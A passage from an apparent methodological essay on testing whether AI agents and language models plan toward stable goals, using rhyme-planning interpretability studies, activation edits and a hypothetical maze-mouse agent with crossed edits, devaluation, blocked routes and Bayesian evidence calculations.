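This resembles rerouting because the edit changes the destination and the model changes the words that lead to it. In the carrot line, "like" fits partly because of the word three places later. So the model can't be choosing each word only from the words before it, without representing the ending.

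A chain of associations could still explain the result, provided that it starts from the planned ending. In the trace, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons such as "like a". Any link between a likely ending and the words that tend to come before it would help a model predict the next word. Such a link could supply "like" without comparing possible lines or checking that each new word still allows the line to end in "rabbit". It does contain some information about which steps lead to which outcomes, as the Sokoban network's weights do when they extend a path backwards from a target. The rhyming edit therefore tests whether earlier choices depend on a later outcome, which planning requires, but not whether the model compares different ways of reaching that outcome.

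The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested the idea on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

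Their edit is simpler. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference between the two averages to the activation at a single token. The edited models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as the unedited models rhymed correctly. In one example, the edit changed the end of a second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

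Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words of a line lead to its rhyme. They removed the last word from second lines that the models had written and asked the models to supply it without seeing the first line. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had made that rhyme more likely.

Planning, as they define it, can take very little computation. In another of their tasks, the models answered questions with a noun such as "eye" or "heart", and an edit at the end of the question changed both the noun and the "a" or "an" before it. This counts as planning on their definition because the model represents a later word and uses it to choose an earlier one. But the model could choose the article with a two-entry rule, using "an" if the planned noun begins with a vowel sound and "a" if it doesn't. Maar and colleagues accept that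 rhyming, too, may need only a limited, heuristic kind of planning. A harder test would be to force an unexpected word into the middle of the line and check whether the model could still end sensibly on "rabbit".

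## Which combination of edits would separate a stable goal from a reactive mapping?

A researcher could separate a stable goal from a reactive mapping by running several tests on the same agent. She would edit its goal as well as its record of the surroundings, make an outcome worthless, close the usual route, and check whether a single objective predicts its choices in new settings. She needs all of these tests because, for each one, some reactive system can pass it.

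### Writing down the predictions first

An edit can help decide between two explanations only if they predict different responses to it, so researchers should write down the predictions before running the edit. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, ask for this in experiments that use AI agents as models of mental illness.

Their example is learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. The other was that passivity was the default and animals with control learned to suppress it. Both explanations fitted the shock experiments for decades. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness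 was learned, these rats should later have behaved like other rats that had been able to end the shocks. Instead, a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

Such tests are rare for machines. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. Three tested a theory against rival theories, but none of those three tests was conclusive.

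The invented mouse is in a ring-shaped corridor of twelve squares, numbered like the hours on a clock, and can move clockwise or anticlockwise. Every version of the ring contains cheese and water. A light is red when only the cheese earns a reward and blue when only the water does. The mouse starts at 6, with the cheese at 9 and the water at 3. When the light is red, the mouse goes clockwise and reaches the cheese in three steps.

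The researcher keeps three kinds of situation out of training and then uses edits to produce them:

- Swapped: the cheese is at 3, the water is at 9, and the water is the object to reach.
- Spoiled: the water is the object to reach, but it is stale. In training some cheese was mouldy and earned nothing, but the water was always fresh.
- Closed: the cheese is the object to reach and square 8 is closed. In training a closed square never lay on the shorter way to the rewarded object.

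| Kind of mouse | Swapped | Spoiled | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table that copies similar entries | Goes the wrong way | Still heads for the water | Gets stuck |
| Greedy rule: take the shorter way to the rewarded object | Goes the right way | Still heads for the water | Gets stuck |
| Cached values | Goes the wrong way | Still heads for the water | Gets stuck |
| Successor representation | Goes the right way | Loses its preference | Gets stuck |
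| Planner | Goes the right way | Loses its preference | Goes round the other way |

With learning off, the cached values can't change, so they behave like the lookup table here. The successor representation in the table built its visit counts while wandering the ring at random, and other versions would perform differently. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* simulates a version that recomputes the counts from single steps before each choice. It finds detours but misses a better reward that lies off its old routes. Another version replays stored moves between choices, and after 10,000 replays it matched a full planner on every test. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes a version that partly adapts to changed transitions without replay. The researcher therefore has to specify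 which version she is testing against.

In the 2017 simulations, poor settings could make a capable algorithm fail, but no settings made an incapable one pass, so a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A researcher who can't work out the predictions by hand can simulate each algorithm, as *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* does with 1,000 runs per algorithm and condition.

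### Crossing a state edit with a goal edit

Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour may be that goals combine flexibly with knowledge of the world. If the mouse has a goal separate from its record of the ring, the effect of changing the goal should depend on where the objects are.

To test this, the researcher edits the positions of the objects with the goal fixed, then the goal with the positions fixed, and then both. For the goal, she edits the feature that represents which object to reach, while the light in the picture stays red. The correct first moves from square 6 are:

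| | Cheese at 9, water at 3 | Edited positions: cheese at 3, water at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: cheese | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
| Edited goal: water | Anticlockwise | Clockwise |

Either edit alone should reverse the mouse's direction, and both together should restore it. Suppose instead that the positions and the goal feature affect the move separately, and the network adds up their effects. Without edits, the natural log of the odds of going anticlockwise is −2, a probability of 12 per cent. Each edit adds 4. One edit brings the log odds to 2, or 88 per cent, so the network passes both single-edit tests. Both edits bring them to 6, and the mouse goes anticlockwise 99.8 per cent of the time when it should go clockwise. A lookup table with no entry for the double edit would make the same mistake if it copied the entry for either single edit.

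Moving the cheese alone fills only the top row of this table, and if the cheese is the only object, there is nothing else for the mouse to want. The top row is also ambiguous, because the mouse would go anticlockwise whether the edit encoded "the cheese is at 3", "go to whatever is at 3" or "move anticlockwise". The last cell helps to expose a supposed goal edit that has actually changed the mouse's record of the ring. If that edit wrote "cheese at 3, water at 9", it would work alone, but adding the position edit would change nothing and the mouse would still go anticlockwise. This check would miss an edit that swapped the two positions, whatever they were, because two swaps cancel out. The researcher should therefore also use a probe to confirm that the goal edit leaves the recorded positions unchanged.

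The design tests whether the network combines a choice of object with the positions of the objects, so it doesn't matter whether "the water gives the reward" counts as a belief, a question that also arises in the dispute over channel 55. But the greedy rule combines them too, and it gets all four cells right without computing where any move leads.

Mini and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. Besides the cheese vector, they computed a "top-right vector" by comparing activations in the original maze with those in a maze whose path reached further into the top right corner. In 100 mazes, adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely. In the maze they show, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

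These edits don't make a crossed test, because both push the mouse towards the corner and a network that merely added the two pushes would give the same result. Both may also have changed the network's record of the maze, since subtracting the cheese vector often acts like hiding the cheese, and the top-right vector comes from a change in the walls. Mini and colleagues instead think the network tracks a priority for the corner, which the top-right vector raises.

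Abel and Ho describe a case that suggests a harder version of the test. A rat could have the goal of reaching both a big cheese and a small blue one, or both the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals, it would work out a new route past all three. If researchers could edit both goals into a network at once, they could see whether it combines the goals or only averages the routes.

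Some agents may have no goal feature to edit. A mouse that has only looked for cheese doesn't need a feature that represents "cheese is the goal", because training could have built that goal into its weights. If the researcher can't find such a feature, the bottom row stays empty, but that isn't evidence against a goal.

### Making an outcome worthless

Devaluation lowers the value of an outcome without replacing the goal. Experimenters devalue food for rats by pairing it with illness or, as *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, by feeding the animal until it is full. In the mouse, the researcher can subtract the activations for fresh cheese from those for mouldy cheese to get a "spoiled" feature, then write that feature onto the water. If the network has one record of an object's value and uses it to choose a direction, the mouse should stop preferring the water's side. If it learned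 only to avoid things that look like mouldy cheese, it should still prefer that side.

She also writes "spoiled" onto the cheese when the mouse is supposed to reach the water. This should not affect the mouse's behavior, so if the mouse slows down or wanders, the edit has probably disturbed it in some general way. She withholds rewards during the test, as experimenters do with rats.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for an agent trained by rewards. The researcher trains one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer, then makes one outcome worthless. She tests both copies without feedback and checks whether they can identify which response earns which outcome. If a copy keeps responding for the worthless outcome, she silences the pathway from cue to response. On Schulz and Scheuber's account of habits, only the long-trained copy should keep responding for that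 outcome. It should still identify which response earns which outcome, and silencing the pathway should make it sensitive to the outcomes' value again. The rival account, which attributes the behavior to a deficit in goal-directed control, predicts that both copies will keep responding, identify the outcomes less accurately, and remain insensitive to their value after the silencing.

According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation even after very long training. A researcher can try something similar in a network by silencing one pathway, but only if she can tell the two pathways apart.

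Silencing matters most for language models, which are trained on text about how people respond when something loses its value. A model told that an outcome is worthless might continue the text as people would. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to forecast the result. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after trauma stories and fell after relaxation texts. Three outside models predicted the direction and size of both changes. Such a forecast can't account for a change that follows silencing, because the text is the same with and without it.

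### Removing the usual means

The successor representation passes the devaluation test, so the researcher also needs to close a route. With the cheese at 9 and square 8 closed, a mouse at square 6 has to go nine steps the other way, past the water. She should score its first move, because a mouse with the rule "if you get stuck, turn round and keep going" would also reach the cheese. That mouse would go to 7, turn back, and take eleven steps in all. The first move shows whether the network took the closed square into account before the mouse ran into it.

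Even a planner might fail. Abel and Ho point out that a good model for planning can leave out details that don't affect the plan, as a driver can ignore bike paths. A closed square never affected the best route in this mouse's training, so its network may not represent closed squares. The researcher should use a probe to check that the network represents them before she counts a failure as evidence against planning.

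The researcher should also check what the edit changed in the model. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent can miss its goal and still act sensibly given its mistaken record of the world. If she tries to mark square 8 closed but a probe on a later layer shows square 7 closed, she should score the move as if square 7 were closed. She has to run the probe before she looks at the move, so that she can't pick whichever reading makes the move look sensible.

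### Testing stability

Suppose now that the light is off and both objects give reward, 10 for the cheese and 8 for the water. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a planner that maximises reward should choose the cheese if it is at most two steps further away than the water, since 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 but 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. This limit doesn't depend on how far away the water is or on the size of the ring. A mouse that goes for cheese only when it is close might choose cheese at three steps over water at one, but not cheese at six steps over water at four, although the cheese is two steps further away in both cases.

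The researcher estimates the limit in one group of settings, writes it down, and uses it to predict choices in others with larger rings, different wall colours or a different starting square. The order matters because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, for any behaviour, some reward function can be found afterwards that fits it. The researcher can also rescue a failed objective by adding conditions, such as "cheese when it is near, otherwise water". The new objective may describe the mouse accurately, but it needs testing in further settings, and the longer the list of conditions, the more it resembles a lookup table.

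### Why a thermostat passes Powers's test

Psychologists have an older test for what a system is trying to achieve. *Introduction to Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, 1990) describes control as bringing some aspect of the outside world to a specific state. Because the world keeps changing, no single action always produces that state. In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the researcher therefore guesses which variable the system controls, applies a disturbance that ought to change it, and sees whether the system's actions, whatever they are, cancel the effect. If the variable moves as far as it would without the system, the guess was wrong.

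Suppose someone opens a window in winter, and without heating the room would cool from 20 to 12 degrees. With a working thermostat it stays near 20, so the thermostat controls the temperature. IAPCT (2022), an association that studies Powers's theory, lists changes in the outside temperature and in the number of people in the room as other disturbances that a thermostat counteracts.

The thermostat passes the stability test because its one response depends on the variable it controls. It heats while the room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough, so the temperature stays constant without any prediction. But it fails the test of blocked means, because if the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps switching on the broken heater, even in a room with a fireplace.

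Powers's test can still help show what the mouse pursues. The researcher moves the edited cheese several times during one walk and checks whether the mouse keeps closing the distance to it. If the mouse were pursuing the top right corner instead, moving the cheese would not change its path. An article in *The Psychologist* describes a sugary meal as a disturbance to a controlled blood sugar level, not a stimulus that causes a response. One edit to the cheese could likewise be a stimulus to a mapping or a disturbance to a controlled distance, and the mouse would turn the same way in both cases.

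### How much ten trials are worth

Suppose edits sometimes fail, so a planner makes the predicted move 90 per cent of the time, while a local rule makes it 50 per cent of the time. Each predicted move then multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and any other move multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Result | Evidence for the planner |
|---|---|
| 10 hits in 10 | 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1 |
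| 9 in 10 | 1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40 to 1 |
| 8 in 10 | 1.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 4.4 to 1 |
| 7 in 10 | 1.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.5 to 1, or 2 to 1 for the rule |

A researcher who starts with a one-in-three probability that the system is a planner should raise it to 99.4 per cent after ten hits in ten trials, but only to about 69 per cent after eight. On plain edits, a planner and a reactive mapping would both be expected to hit 90 per cent of the time, so no number of trials can distinguish them.

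The choice of test can matter more than the number of trials. In the closed ring the greedy rule points the wrong way, so it might produce the planner's move only when noise reverses the mouse, about 10 per cent of the time. Each hit then favours the planner by 9 to 1, and three hits favour it by 729 to 1, which is stronger evidence than ten hits in the table. Against a rule that makes the right move 80 per cent of the time, ten hits in ten favour the planner by only about 3.2 to 1.

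The researcher has to do the calculation separately for each rival model. Ten hits on the devaluation test are strong evidence against a lookup table but no evidence against the successor representation. The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent, and ten edits to one ring with the mouse on one square are closer to a single trial repeated. The 90 per cent figure for the planner is also a guess unless she measures how often the same kind of edit works in familiar situations.

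### Controls

A network can be copied exactly, so an unedited copy in the same ring gives a clean baseline. The other controls account for effects an edit might have besides changing the intended feature.

One control is to add random vectors of the same size as the edit to the activations. If these also send the mouse the long way round, the result may come from disturbing its usual route. One random vector isn't enough, since Bush and colleagues got very different success rates from different sets of random vectors.

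**Edits to irrelevant features.** The researcher might edit the wall colour, or close a square that is on neither route. A planner should ignore these edits. Because they change real features, they disturb the network more naturally than random numbers do. Schulz and Scheuber add a check for general damage, in which abilities unrelated to the edit should stay intact.

**One-time and repeated edits.** A researcher who repeats an edit at every step might be steering the mouse square by square, especially if the edit contains a direction. If she applies it once, the mouse has to complete the route itself, but this works only if its network has memory to carry the information forward. A network without memory reads the real picture again at the next step, so she can instead repeat the edit for half the walk and then stop. The mouse should then turn towards the real cheese. If it stays on its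 earlier course, something other than the edited feature is driving it.

### If a compact rule passes everything

Suppose the mouse passes all these tests, and the researcher then traces the network and finds that it follows a short rule. If the rewarded object isn't spoiled, the mouse takes the shorter way to it, unless a closed square blocks that way, in which case it takes the other. This rule never compares the lengths of two complete routes after a closure. Does a network that follows it differ from a planner?

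There is a good argument that it isn't. To apply the rule, the network has to compute whether the closed square lies between the mouse and the object, and in a ring nothing else about the closure affects the best move. The replaying algorithm described above also matched a full planner's choices, using predictions it had stored in advance. Abel and Ho compare goals to sentences that differ in form but share a meaning: "eat out less" and "cook at home more" specify much the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on how the researcher formalises goals and internal probes depend on how she interprets the network's states. On that view, once the rule and the planner agree on every test, there is no further fact about which one the mouse is.

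The counterargument is that "everything" covers only what is on the researcher's list. Suppose she opens a passage of three squares across the ring from 6 to 12. With square 8 closed, the mouse can now reach the cheese at 9 through the middle in seven steps, while the rule still sends it nine steps round the outside. A planner needs only the new connections to find the shorter route. Time limits can also separate the replaying algorithm from a planner. The algorithm fails the detour if it has too little time between choices to replay moves, whereas a planner searches at the moment of choice and may choose badly if that time is cut short.

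Both arguments seem right within limits. For the kinds of changes already tested, the rule predicts the mouse's moves as well as "it plans to reach the cheese" does, so the likelihood calculation can't favour either description. The choice of description matters when someone calls the mouse a "planner" to predict what it will do in a corridor of a new shape, because the rule gives no reason to expect it to find the way through the middle.
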